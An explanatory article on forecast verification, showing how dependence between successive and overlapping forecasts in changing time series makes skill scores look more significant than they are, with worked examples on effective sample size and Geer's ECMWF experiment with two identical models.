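# Dependence between successive forecasts in changing time series, and why it makes forecast skill look larger than it is

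## Forecast scores, skill and chance

Forecast verification judges how good forecasts were by comparing them with what later happened. Weather services, economists, investors and organisers of forecasting tournaments usually do this by averaging some measure of error over many forecasts. People trust the average more when it covers more forecasts, but they trust it too much when one forecaster keeps forecasting the same changing series, because the results then depend on one another and there are fewer independent tests than forecasts.

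Suppose a commentator predicts at the end of every month that the stock market will be higher in twelve months. The commentator does this for 60 months, and all 60 predictions come true because the market is in one long rise. If each prediction were an independent coin toss, the chance of such a record would be about one in a billion billion. But consecutive predictions share eleven of their twelve months of market history. The whole record spans 71 months, which has room for only five twelve-month windows that don't overlap. The chance of five correct tosses in a row is one in 32. Even five may be too many trials to count, since the same long rise determined the outcome in every window, and the record may amount to only one.

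### Loss and skill

A loss measures how wrong a forecast was, so lower is better. For a quantity such as the inflation rate, the usual loss is the squared error, so a forecast of 2% followed by an outcome of 5% has a loss of 9. For a probability, the usual loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. The commentator's horizon is twelve months, and the forecasts overlap because the commentator makes a new one every month.

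Average loss means little until there is something to compare it with. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists linked to the World Meteorological Organization, offers a made-up year of daily rain forecasts, 83% of them correct. That sounds impressive. But it rained on only 105 of the 365 days, so a person who said "no rain" every morning would have been right 71% of the time. For this reason meteorologists measure skill against a reference forecast, a simple forecast that takes no special ability, such as "no change" or the historical average. The skill score is

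$$\text{skill score} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's average loss}}{\text{reference forecast's average loss}}$$

A perfect forecaster gets 1, a forecaster no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which introduced the Brier score, Brier (1950) scored ten real forecasts of rain at 0.19. (Brier added the squared differences for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the modern score but leaves the skill score unchanged.) It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.19/0.42, or about 0.55, so the forecaster's average loss was 55% lower than the reference's. But nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times in ten. If the past climate had suggested 20%, the reference would have scored 0.44 and the skill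 score would have been 0.57.

If the commentator says "90% likely to be higher" 60 times and is right every time, the average Brier score is 0.01. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the commentator's skill score against that reference is 0.96. If the market has historically risen in three out of four twelve-month periods, a reference that always forecasts 75% scores 0.0625, and the skill score drops to 0.84. Both skill scores are very high, but neither depends on the number of forecasts, so one correct forecast at 90% would have produced the same two values.

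Brier remarked that a forecaster who gives the same probability on every occasion shows no ability to tell one occasion from another, but can still earn credit for recognising that the whole period will depart from normal. The commentator may have recognised that the market would have a few good years, but that would be a single judgement, and the scoring credits it 60 times.

### Standard errors and false positives

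Comparisons between two forecasters usually use the loss differential, which is one forecaster's loss minus the other's on the same target. In an illustration from *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012), a survey of professional forecasters predicts US inflation with an average squared error of 1.80, while forecasts derived from inflation-indexed bonds have one of 1.92. The average loss differential is −0.12 in the survey's favour, and the survey's skill score with the bonds as reference is about 6%. One of the two would almost certainly come out ahead in a finite sample even if they were equally good in the long run, so Diebold asks whether the winner is "truly superior or merely lucky".

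Answering it takes a standard error, which measures how far an average from a limited sample typically strays from the average that an endless supply of forecasts would give. The textbook formula is

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual values and $n$ is how many there are. Say the inflation comparison covers 60 months and the monthly loss differentials have a standard deviation of 0.4. (Diebold gives neither number.) The standard error is then 0.052, and −0.12 lies 2.3 standard errors from zero. If the two sources were equally good, chance would produce a gap that wide only about 2% of the time. By the common convention, which treats anything under 5% as significant, the survey wins.

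The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ assumes that the observations are uncorrelated, as independent ones are. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If two observations each have variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$. Averaging therefore halves the variance when $\rho = 0$ but doesn't reduce it when $\rho = 1$, because the second observation is then a copy of the first. Sixty observations make 1,770 pairs, and using $s/\sqrt{n}$ means assuming that their covariances sum to zero.

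If the true standard error in the inflation example is double the textbook one, the gap is only 1.2 standard errors from zero. Chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, which leaves little case for the survey. Doubling is realistic. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (Pohle, Zahn and Lerch, 2026) compared an economic model whose parameters drift over time with the same model held fixed, on forecasts of GDP growth, inflation and the US federal funds rate. The drifting model's skill score started at 15% and declined at longer horizons. The confidence band around these estimates (a range of skill scores compatible with the data) was about twice as wide when it allowed for dependence over time as when it assumed independence.

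This matters most for the false-positive rate, which is how often a test shows a difference in skill when there is none. A test at the 5% level should have a false-positive rate of 5%, but if the true standard error is twice the calculated one, the rate is about 33%. *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* (Kirchner, 1996), a set of teaching notes for environmental scientists, reports simulations of a closely related problem, in which a trend line is fitted to 100 points that have no trend but whose errors carry over from one point to the next. With a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors, a 5% test showed a trend roughly 30% of the time. With a correlation of 0.9, it could do so more than half the time. Collecting more data makes the problem worse in this setting.

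The same problem affects comparisons of averages in climate research. Zwiers and von Storch (1993), in *Taking Serial Correlation into Account in Tests of the Mean*, give the example of using daily readings from the winter of 1992/93 to test whether Hamburg and Victoria, in Canada, have the same long-term average winter temperature. A standard t-test on those readings will find a difference too often, because one mild day tends to follow another and all the days come from a single winter.

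### Series that carry their past with them

Mild days that follow mild days are an example of autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with its own earlier values. For a series $y_1, \dots, y_T$ with average $\bar{y}$, the autocorrelation at lag $k$, meaning between values $k$ steps apart, is

$$r_k = \frac{\sum_{t=k+1}^{T}(y_{t-k}-\bar{y})(y_t-\bar{y})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\bar{y})^2}$$

The simplest model of it is the AR(1) series (short for autoregressive of order one), in which each value is a fixed fraction $\phi$ of the previous one plus fresh noise $\varepsilon_t$:

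$$y_t = \phi\, y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad -1 < \phi < 1$$

Adding a constant shifts the level of the series and changes nothing else of importance here. In an AR(1) series the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $\phi^k$, so it fades geometrically. The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Autocorrelations and Autoregressive Models* checks this against 51 monthly values of an index of yields on US inflation-indexed bonds. The lag-1 autocorrelation is 0.814, and raising it to successive powers comes close to what the data show:

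| Lag in months | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation in the data | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| AR(1) prediction | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.36 |

After five months more than a third of the correlation is still there.

An AR(1) series wanders, but it keeps being pulled back towards the same average. That makes it stationary: its mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. In symbols, for every date $t$,

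$$E(y_t) = \mu, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(y_t, y_{t-k}) = \gamma(k)$$

so the covariance depends on the gap $k$ and never on the date. If $\phi$ reaches 1 the pull disappears, and the result is a random walk, a series that moves from its last value by an unpredictable step:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

A random walk is not stationary, because the variance of its distance from the starting point grows with every step and it has no fixed average to return to. Series with a lasting trend aren't stationary either. The Duke University course page *Stationarity and differencing* points out that if a series keeps rising, its average so far will always underestimate its future average.

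Kirchner stresses that the problem comes from autocorrelation in the errors and that autocorrelation in the variable itself is harmless, so forecasts of a persistent series aren't necessarily hard to evaluate. If someone forecasts a random walk one step ahead by predicting no change, the series is highly persistent, but each forecast error is just the latest step $\varepsilon_t$, so the errors are independent if the steps are. Diebold makes a similar point about good forecasters in general, whose one-step-ahead errors should be unpredictable because they could have corrected any predictable error.

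A forecaster who looks twelve steps ahead every month loses this protection. Each error is the sum of twelve steps, eleven of which are also in the next error. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) notes that overlapping horizons mechanically produce correlated loss differentials, so the effective sample is smaller than the nominal one. Any check for autocorrelation therefore has to use the losses, or the loss differentials when there are two forecasters. The commentator never missed, so all 60 losses are 0.01 and there is no variation from which to estimate a standard error.

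### Three ways to look better than one is

Dependence is only one reason apparent skill can exceed real skill, and it helps to treat the others separately because their remedies differ.

Dependent results lead people to understate the uncertainty of a score, though the score itself may be fair. A weak reference forecast inflates the skill score directly. The commentator's skill score was 0.84 against the historical frequency but 0.96 against a coin toss, and a longer record would only make the inflated figure look more secure. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, showed that this can happen by accident in standard weather statistics, when scorers pool places or dates with different base rates. Selection can also make chance look like skill. Among 100 people who guess independently at five coin tosses, about three will get all five right, and anyone who picks out one of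 those three afterwards will have found a perfect record produced by chance. A larger standard error would correct the understated uncertainty in the commentator's case, but not the weak reference. Selection needs a correction for how many records someone looked through.

In a stationary series, dependence makes people understate uncertainty without biasing the average loss. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values whether or not the terms are related, so if every forecast has an expected loss of 0.2, the average loss over 60 forecasts also has an expected value of 0.2, however strongly the losses are correlated. Pohle and colleagues also rely on the average converging to its true value as the sample grows, under fairly mild conditions on the dependence, and skill scores converge with it. A skill score is a ratio of two averages, so in a short sample it can be somewhat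 biased even when both averages are unbiased. Correlation slows the convergence. *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models* (2022), which studies the same statistical problem in biological measurements, explains that the stronger the autocorrelation, the less information each extra sample adds, and that treating the samples as independent makes estimates look too precise.

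An unbiased score is right on average over many possible histories, but a forecaster has only one. If the market's yearly changes were stationary, the commentator's average score over thousands of reruns of those 71 months would be right. Some reruns would contain a long rise and a perfect record. Others would contain a crash, with perhaps a dozen wrong calls in a row, each with a penalty of 0.81.

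## The effective number of forecasts in a run

How far an average loss from a single history may lie from its long-run value depends on how strongly the losses move together. Take $n$ losses from a stationary series, each with variance $\sigma^2$, and write $\rho_k$ for the correlation between two losses that are $k$ forecasts apart. The variance of their sum is the total of an $n \times n$ table of covariances. The diagonal holds $n$ entries of $\sigma^2$. Off the diagonal there are $n-1$ pairs of neighbouring losses, $n-2$ pairs that are two apart, and so on, and each pair appears twice. Dividing the total by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

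$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar L) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n^2}\left[n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}(n-k)\rho_k\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

With two losses this is $\sigma^2(1+\rho)/2$, as before. With independent losses the sum vanishes and leaves $\sigma^2/n$. The effective number of forecasts is whatever number makes the simple formula correct again:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar L) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

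Zięba (2010), in *Effective number of observations and unbiased estimators of variance for autocorrelated data*, traces the variance formula to a 1935 geophysics paper by Julius Bartels and lists about ten names under which meteorologists, acousticians and others have since introduced the effective number, often without knowing of one another's work. If all the correlations are positive, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is smaller than $n$, and it falls toward 1 as the correlations approach 1. Negative correlations, which may occur when a good forecast tends to follow a bad one, can raise it above $n$.

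An AR(1) series has $\rho_k = \rho^k$, where $\rho$ is the correlation at lag 1, and this allows a shortcut. If the correlation dies out long before the record ends, $k/n$ is close to zero at all the lags that matter. What remains is the geometric series $\rho + \rho^2 + \dots = \rho/(1-\rho)$, so the denominator becomes $1 + 2\rho/(1-\rho) = (1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ and

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

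At $\rho = 0.5$, three forecasts count as one independent forecast, and at $\rho = 0.9$, nineteen do. For other patterns of correlation, the effective number of forecasts in a long record is $n$ divided by $1 + 2\sum\rho_k$. Multiplying this divisor by $\sigma^2$ gives the long-run variance, and dividing that variance by $n$ and taking the square root gives the standard error of the average. These formulas assume that correlations fade with distance in time, which may not be true of a batch of questions that share one cause.

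### 75 hits in 120 calls

Suppose an analyst makes one up-or-down call a month for ten years and gets 75 of the 120 right. Guesses would be right half the time on average, each with a variance of 0.25, so the standard error of the hit rate is $\sqrt{0.25/120} = 0.046$. The analyst's hit rate of 62.5% is 12.5 percentage points above one half, or $z = 2.7$ standard errors. Guessing would produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about 0.6% of the time.

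Now suppose the hits come in runs, with an autocorrelation of 0.7 at lag 1, 0.49 at lag 2, 0.34 at lag 3 and so on. A guesser's next call then has an 85% chance of turning out like the last one, and runs of hits or misses last between six and seven months on average. The shortcut gives $n_{\text{eff}} = 120 \times 0.3/1.7 \approx 21$. The standard error rises to 0.109 and $z$ falls to 1.15, and guessing would produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. (The full formula gives 21.7 effective calls and $z = 1.16$, so the shortcut makes little difference here.) To be significant at the 5% level, the analyst would need 86 hits in 120, compared with 71 if the calls were independent. At the observed hit rate, the record would have to be about 350 months, or 29 years, long.

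A guesser's hits can come in runs only if both the calls and the outcomes persist. If up and down are equally common in each, and the calls are independent of the outcomes, the autocorrelation of the hits is the product of the autocorrelations of the calls and the outcomes. For an analyst who holds a view for months in a market that trends for months, both might be 0.84, which would make the autocorrelation of the hits about 0.7. If the analyst instead tossed a coin every month, the hits would be independent however long the market's trends lasted.

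Making calls daily instead of monthly would add almost nothing to the analyst's effective number. Zięba shows that sampling a continuous AR(1) process ever more densely over a fixed time $T$ raises the effective number only to a limit of $T/(2T_0)$, where $T_0$ is the time the correlation takes to fall to about 37%. If the correlation drops to 0.7 after one month, $T_0$ is 2.8 months, and ten years contain at most about 21.4 effective calls. Monthly calls already supply 21.2 of them.

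### Why the correction is too small in short records

The example assumed an autocorrelation of 0.7, but in practice an evaluator has to estimate it from the same record, and the estimate tends to be too low. The sample autocorrelation is calculated from the difference between each loss and the record's average. In a short record, a persistent series can stay mostly above or below its long-run mean, which moves the record's average in the same direction. The losses then seem to keep returning to that average, which makes them look less persistent than they are.

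Deviations from a record's own average sum to zero, so the square of that sum is also zero. The square equals the sum of the squared deviations times $1 + 2\sum r_k$, where $r_k$ are the sample autocorrelations at every lag from 1 to $n-1$. The sample autocorrelations must therefore add up to −1/2 in every record, even if the true autocorrelations are all positive, and anyone who puts them all into $1 + 2\sum\rho_k$ to compute the effective number will divide by zero. Thiébaux and Zwiers (1984), in *The interpretation and estimation of effective sample size*, tried several ways of estimating the effective number. As Zwiers and von Storch recount, putting all the sample autocorrelations into the full formula, with its weights $1 - k/n$, produced highly variable estimates and very poor tests. Cutting the sum off after a fixed number of lags worked better, and deriving the autocorrelations from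 a fitted time series model worked better still.

Even a fitted AR(1) model, which needs only the lag-1 value, inherits the bias. To a first approximation the estimate falls short of the true $\rho$ by

$$\frac{1+3\rho}{n}$$

which *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) gives as the standard large-sample result, with a warning that it isn't accurate enough for very short series. *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013) traces this kind of formula to Marriott and Pope in 1954, and reports that the bias is worse when the mean has to be estimated too, as it always does with forecast losses. In the simulations of *Robust estimation of the autocorrelation function via forward ratios* (2026), having to estimate the mean made sample autocorrelations less accurate, mostly through bias, and the effect became negligible in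 long series. Isolated outliers, on the other hand, caused a bias that hardly shrank as the series got longer. That matters for squared errors, where one very bad forecast can dwarf the rest. It adds a great deal to the denominator of $r_k$ and little to the numerator, which pulls the estimate towards zero.

With 50 forecasts and a true $\rho$ of 0.9, the bias is about $3.7/50 = 0.074$, so a typical estimate is 0.826. The shortcut then gives 4.8 effective forecasts, instead of the 2.6 it would give with the true value. The full formula gives 5.3 instead of 3.2. The estimated variance of a single loss is also too low, because the losses in a short record haven't had time to spread over their full range. Zięba shows that the usual sample variance falls short by a fraction of roughly $1/n_{\text{eff}}$, here about 30%. Together, the two errors make the true standard error about one and a half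 times the corrected one.

Zwiers and von Storch measured the consequences by simulation. They generated 1,000 AR(1) series for each of several lengths and levels of persistence, all with a true mean of zero, and tested at the 5% level whether the mean was zero, using an effective number estimated from each series. At $\rho = 0.9$ they found:

| Length of series | True effective number | Average estimate | False-positive rate |
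|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 31% |
| 30 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 25% |
| 60 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 17% |
| 120 | 6.9 | 9.7 | 12% |
| 240 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 9% |

When they supplied the true effective number instead of an estimate, the excess of false positives disappeared, so the estimate had caused it. The test became too cautious in short series, with a false-positive rate of 1.4% at length 60 and zero at 15 and 30. They advise using the estimated correction only when the true effective number is above about 30, which at $\rho = 0.9$ means about 570 forecasts. Below that, they suggest starting with a deliberately low guess of the effective number, because a result that is significant with a low guess would also be significant with the true value.

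They also calculated how large the uncorrected statistic must be when $\rho$ is uncertain. They simulated 240,000 series with true lag-1 correlations spread evenly from 0 to 1, then examined those whose sample value was close to a given number. For 120 observations with a sample autocorrelation of 0.7, the uncorrected statistic must exceed 5.7 to be significant at the 5% level. The shortcut gives a threshold of only 4.7, and the analyst with 75 hits has a statistic of 2.7. For 60 observations with a sample autocorrelation of 0.8, the simulated threshold is 13.6, compared with about 6 from the shortcut. The simulated threshold is higher because a high estimate from a short record can come from a series whose true correlation is very close to 1, where the effective number is very small. The simulated series were Gaussian, so the thresholds are only a guide for hits and misses.

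Climate researchers commonly replace the actual number of data with an estimated effective number. In *Hypothesis testing for autocorrelated short climate time series* (2014), Guemas, Auger and Doblas-Reyes note that the classical formula for the effective number can be proved only under certain assumptions. One is that the series is stationary, which is why Zięba excludes random walks.

Thiébaux and Zwiers point out, and Zwiers and von Storch repeat, that the effective number also depends on the quantity being estimated. A correction that suits an average loss may therefore not suit a skill score. The formula above is for an average. For the variance of an AR(1) series, Zięba gives an effective number of roughly $n(1-\rho^2)/(1+\rho^2)$. A series of 120 values with $\rho = 0.7$ then has an effective number of about 21 for its mean and about 41 for its variance.

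### When good forecasts make the problem worse

Wilks (2010), in *Sampling distributions of the Brier score and Brier skill score*, derived a separate correction to each score for dependence between probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. Good forecasts of a persistent event must themselves be persistent, because the better they are, the more closely they resemble the outcomes. Treating poor forecasts as independent may be reasonable. Wilks found that uncorrected confidence intervals for both scores are too narrow, and that the distortion grows as the forecasts become more accurate and as the event becomes rarer.

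This can happen with the Brier score, for example, because the expected loss depends on the forecast probability. If a forecaster's probabilities are well calibrated, so that events given a probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time, the expected loss is $p(1-p)$. During a settled dry spell, the forecaster can give a 5% chance of rain every day, with an expected loss of about 0.05. During an unsettled fortnight, the best forecast may be 50%, with an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster who can tell the two periods apart will therefore have a run of low losses followed by a run of high ones.

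Wilks also found that the skill score is less sensitive to dependence than the Brier score, and that tests based on the skill score are more powerful. This is probably because a difficult spell raises the losses of both the forecaster and the reference, so part of the effect cancels in their ratio. The corrections come from one statistical model of forecasts and outcomes, so they may not carry over to other settings.

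In *Asymptotic variance of Brier (skill) score in the presence of serial correlation*, Lahiri and Yang (2016) derived variances for the Brier score and Brier skill score that allow for general weak dependence. They applied them to probabilities from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters and found that the conventional variances also understated the sampling variability for these economic forecasts.

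### Persistence in the series and persistence in the losses

Jarman and Smith (2018), in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand*, showed by example that the autocorrelation of the predictand, the quantity being forecast, does not reliably reveal dependence between forecast scores. They scored forecasts by ignorance, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In each example, they compared how much the average score varied between stretches of the record before and after they shuffled the scores into random order, which removes the dependence but leaves the scores otherwise unchanged.

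Their example of a persistent series with independent losses is an AR(1) series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9. The forecaster knows the process and issues the correct distribution for the next value, centred on 0.9 times the current one. The score then depends only on the square of the noise $\varepsilon_t$, which is independent from one step to the next, so a thousand such forecasts are a thousand independent tests. Average scores from the real sequence varied no more than those from shuffled sequences.

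Jarman and Smith then scored a forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution of the same series. These scores depend on the square of the series, and their autocorrelation was 0.81, which is 0.9 squared. By the shortcut, a thousand of these forecasts count as about 105 independent ones. The long-run distribution is a common reference forecast, so a skill score for the well-informed forecaster would combine a thousand independent losses with a reference average that has an effective sample of about a hundred.

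For the opposite case, Jarman and Smith used the logistic map, $x_t = 4x_{t-1}(1-x_{t-1})$, whose values vary irregularly between 0 and 1 and have no autocorrelation at any lag. The forecaster knows the equation but sees each value only to two decimal places, and issues a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted next value. The scores, measured relative to those of the long-run distribution, had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.52. This is mostly because the long-run distribution is concentrated near 0 and 1, so the forecaster improves on it least when the value is near 0 or 1, and such values tend to follow one another. For example, 0.99 is followed by 0.04 and then 0.15. An evaluator who checked the series for autocorrelation would find none and wrongly conclude that the scores were independent.

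Jarman and Smith's remaining example is the Lorenz system, three equations for convection whose solution circles one of two centres and switches irregularly between them. The series had an autocorrelation of about 0.94. They forecast it from two kinds of starting conditions, one estimated much more carefully than the other. The scores of the better forecasts had an autocorrelation of 0.5, against 0.31 for the poorer ones. In one stretch of 128 of the better forecasts, the average scores of blocks of 16 had a variance of 0.15 in the original order and 0.05 after shuffling. At small sample sizes, 95% confidence intervals for the better forecasts contained the true score much less often than they should have. For the poorer forecasts, the variance of the block averages was slightly smaller in the original order than after shuffling. Jarman and Smith (2012), in the conference abstract *Misleading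 estimates of forecast quality*, had noted that dependence can sometimes reduce the variance.

In the Lorenz result, as in Wilks, the more accurate forecasts had more dependent losses. The AR(1) result was the opposite, with the ideal forecaster's losses independent and the uninformed forecaster's strongly dependent. The results differ because the noise in the AR(1) series always has the same variance, so every step is equally hard to forecast, while the Lorenz system stays for a while in regions where small errors grow quickly and then in others where they don't. A good forecaster's losses rise and fall as the system moves between these regions. More accurate forecasting removes the dependence that comes from ignoring the present state of the series, but not the dependence that comes from changes in how predictable the series is.

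Bröcker (2018), in *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence*, proved a related result for ensemble forecasts, which are sets of simulated outcomes. An ensemble is reliable if the real outcome behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as its members. If a reliable ensemble forecasts one step ahead and the forecaster knows all earlier outcomes, the ranks of the outcomes among the members are independent, even when the series has an autocorrelation of 0.95. At a horizon of $L$ steps, only ranks fewer than $L$ steps apart can be dependent, because only those forecasts have overlapping target periods. This result applies to the ranks of a reliable ensemble, not to losses in general, and evaluators usually test for reliability because they don't know whether the ensemble is reliable.

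Jarman and Smith recommend the shuffling check for practical use. An evaluator computes the variance of block averages for a range of block lengths, in the original order and after shuffling, and finds how much longer the original blocks must be to have the same variance as the shuffled ones. In the Lorenz example, the average of about 32 consecutive scores was as precise as the average of 16 shuffled ones. The check needs no formula for the autocorrelation and works with any loss, but a short record has too few blocks for a reliable comparison.

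### Geer's experiment with two identical models

All of these examples are simulations or theory. A direct test on real forecasts needs two forecasters known to be equally good, so that every significant difference between them is a false positive. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, built such a pair with the global weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. "Control" was a lower-resolution version of the operational system. "Noise" was scientifically identical, but a technical setting changed the order in which the computer added some numbers, which caused tiny rounding differences. Chaos in the simulated atmosphere magnified these until the two produced visibly different forecasts. Both ran twice a day from January 2011 to July 2013, producing 1,885 forecasts each. A third run matched Control but left out one of seven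 satellite instruments of the same type, as an example of a small but real change.

The main loss was the typical error, in metres, of the forecast height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns several kilometres up. For forecasts five days ahead, the error over the northern hemisphere reached about 65 metres in winter and sometimes fell to 20 in summer. It also stayed high or low for a week or more at a time, since some weather patterns are harder to forecast than others. The autocorrelation of the errors was 0.76 between successive forecasts, 12 hours apart, and 0.6 between forecasts a day apart. By the shortcut, the 1,885 errors were equivalent to about 260 independent ones, and the seasonal cycle would lower that number further.

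Geer therefore worked with paired differences, subtracting Control's error from the other run's error for each forecast, which is the loss differential. Their autocorrelation was only 0.15 at 12 hours and 0.07 at 24 hours, and practically zero after that. Pairing works because most of a forecast's error depends on the weather and only a little on the model. Write the two losses as

$$L^A_t = c_t + a_t, \qquad L^B_t = c_t + b_t$$

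where $c_t$ is the difficulty of that day's weather, which both models face, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are particular to each. The loss differential is $a_t - b_t$. The difficulty drops out, along with the seasons and the persistent weather patterns that caused nearly all the autocorrelation. The scatter shrinks as well: errors that ranged over 45 metres in the course of a year left differences with a standard deviation of less than 2 metres. Pairing can't remove a persistent error that only one model has. In the stratosphere, where systematic errors dominate, Geer found that the paired differences were still strongly autocorrelated.

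Over the full period, leaving out the satellite instrument increased the five-day errors by 0.18 metres, or about 0.5%, which was 4.5 uncorrected standard errors. Noise differed from Control by 0.04 metres, about one standard error, as expected for two models that differ only in the order of some additions. Results over shorter periods were much less reliable. Geer divided the two and a half years into 31 consecutive month-long blocks of 60 forecasts. In nine of them, leaving out the instrument appeared to make no difference or to improve the forecasts slightly. The monthly difference between Noise and Control ranged from −0.4 to +0.7 metres. Taken at face value, the largest difference would mean that reordering the additions made the forecasts about 2% worse.

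Geer checked whether the ordinary t-test allows for this much chance variation by applying it to Noise and Control in every block. Including the southern hemisphere and using horizons of four and ten days gave four practically uncorrelated sets of scores, and so 124 tests. If the paired differences had been independent, 95% of the test statistics should have fallen between about −2.0 and +2.0, but the actual limits were near ±2.5. A finer calculation put the limits at ±2.36, with an uncertainty of 0.16, and blocks of 30 forecasts gave ±2.50. Geer settled on a standard error 1.22 times the textbook value. By that estimate, an uncorrected test at the nominal 5% level has a false-positive rate of about 11%, and the 1,885 paired forecasts are equivalent to about 1,270 independent ones. The satellite result is still significant after the correction, at 3.7 standard errors.

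Very large differences were more common than in a normal distribution, which could also have widened the limits. But when Geer simulated independent differences with tails slightly heavier than the real ones, the limits hardly changed. Simulating normally distributed differences with autocorrelations of 0.15 and 0.07 reproduced the ±2.5 limits.

ECMWF already had a program that corrected for autocorrelation with an AR(1) model, but the correction was too small. An AR(1) series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.15 has a lag-2 autocorrelation of 0.15² ≈ 0.02, whereas the real differences had 0.07. The shortcut formula multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1.15/0.85} = 1.16$. Geer's version, which sets the lag-2 autocorrelation to zero, gives 1.13. A model with two lags, which can match both values, gives 1.22, the same as the experiment. The program was adequate when ECMWF verified one forecast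 a day, for which the right factor is only 1.07, but its correction became too small when ECMWF began verifying two a day.

The program also estimated the autocorrelation afresh from each experiment. Geer simulated series for which the correct factor was 1.22 and estimated it from samples of different sizes. With ten forecasts, the estimates averaged 0.87. With 60, they averaged 1.16 but ranged from 0.65 to 1.98. The program never let the factor fall below 1, so some experiments would have had no correction and others too large a correction. Even 360 forecasts, half a year's worth, left an uncertainty of 0.09. Geer recommends using 1.22, the factor from the long archive, for every experiment of this kind. That solves the short-sample problem for anyone with a long record of similar forecasts. Weather centres have such a record, but the analyst with 120 calls probably doesn't.

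Small errors in the standard error had large effects on which differences appeared significant. Geer cut the archive into eight blocks of 230 forecasts, nearly four months each, and compared the two identical models at every horizon up to ten days. Five of the eight blocks contained at least one significant difference without the correction, but only one did with it. The differences also tended to keep the same sign for three or four forecast days in a row. Error differences at neighbouring horizons are correlated, so if one model beats another at days four, five and six, Geer counts that as one result, even though the model may look consistently better.

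Some evaluators avoid the whole problem by keeping only forecasts that are far enough apart to be independent. Geer calculated what this would cost when testing a change of 0.5% in the five-day error:

| Time between forecasts | Forecasts needed | Days needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 424 | 212 |
| 24 hours | 327 | 327 |
| 48 hours | 286 | 572 |

Widely spaced forecasts each carry more information, but discarding the ones in between loses more information overall. Daily calls added almost nothing to the analyst's monthly ones because an autocorrelation of 0.7 over a month corresponds to one close to 1 over a day. Here neighbouring differences have a correlation of only 0.15, so nearly every extra forecast adds new information, and it is better to keep them all and widen the error bars.

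## Forecasts whose target periods overlap

Geer's neighbouring loss differentials were only weakly correlated. But when forecasts are frequent and reach far ahead, the correlation between neighbouring errors can exceed 0.9, and good forecasting doesn't remove this correlation.

Suppose that every month a forecaster predicts a value $h$ months ahead, making perfect use of all available information. The error of January's forecast becomes known $h$ months later. The forecaster can learn from it from then on, so the errors of later forecasts must be uncorrelated with it. Forecasts made in the $h-1$ months in between are made before that error is known, and they are affected by some of the same unforeseeable events as January's. Forecast errors can therefore be correlated at every lag up to $h-1$, but not at lag $h$ or beyond.

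The size of the correlation is easy to work out if the target is a sum of independent steps, such as the change in a random walk. The error is then the sum of $h$ steps and has variance $h\sigma^2$. Two errors that start $k$ months apart have $h-k$ steps in common, so

$$\mathrm{Corr}(e_t, e_{t+k}) = \frac{h-k}{h} \quad \text{for } k < h$$

Ten-year stock returns that start a year apart share nine years, so their correlation is 0.9 even if the returns of separate years are independent. For five-year returns that start one trading day apart, the correlation is 1,249/1,250, or 0.9992.

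The correlation is lower when shocks to the series fade. In an AR(1) series that keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its value each month, forecast errors $k$ months apart have a correlation of $\phi^k(1-\phi^{2(h-k)})/(1-\phi^{2h})$. With $\phi = 0.8$ and a twelve-month horizon, errors one month apart have a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.92 for a random walk. With $\phi = 0$ the correlation is zero, because each target depends only on that month's noise.

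Researchers often accept overlap to get more data. *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, compares exchange rates with forward rates, the prices agreed today for currency delivered later. It uses weekly data on 15-day, 30-day and 90-day rates to make the sample as large as possible, and warns that this makes the forecast errors serially correlated. At the 90-day horizon, twelve more weekly forecasts follow the first before its outcome is known.

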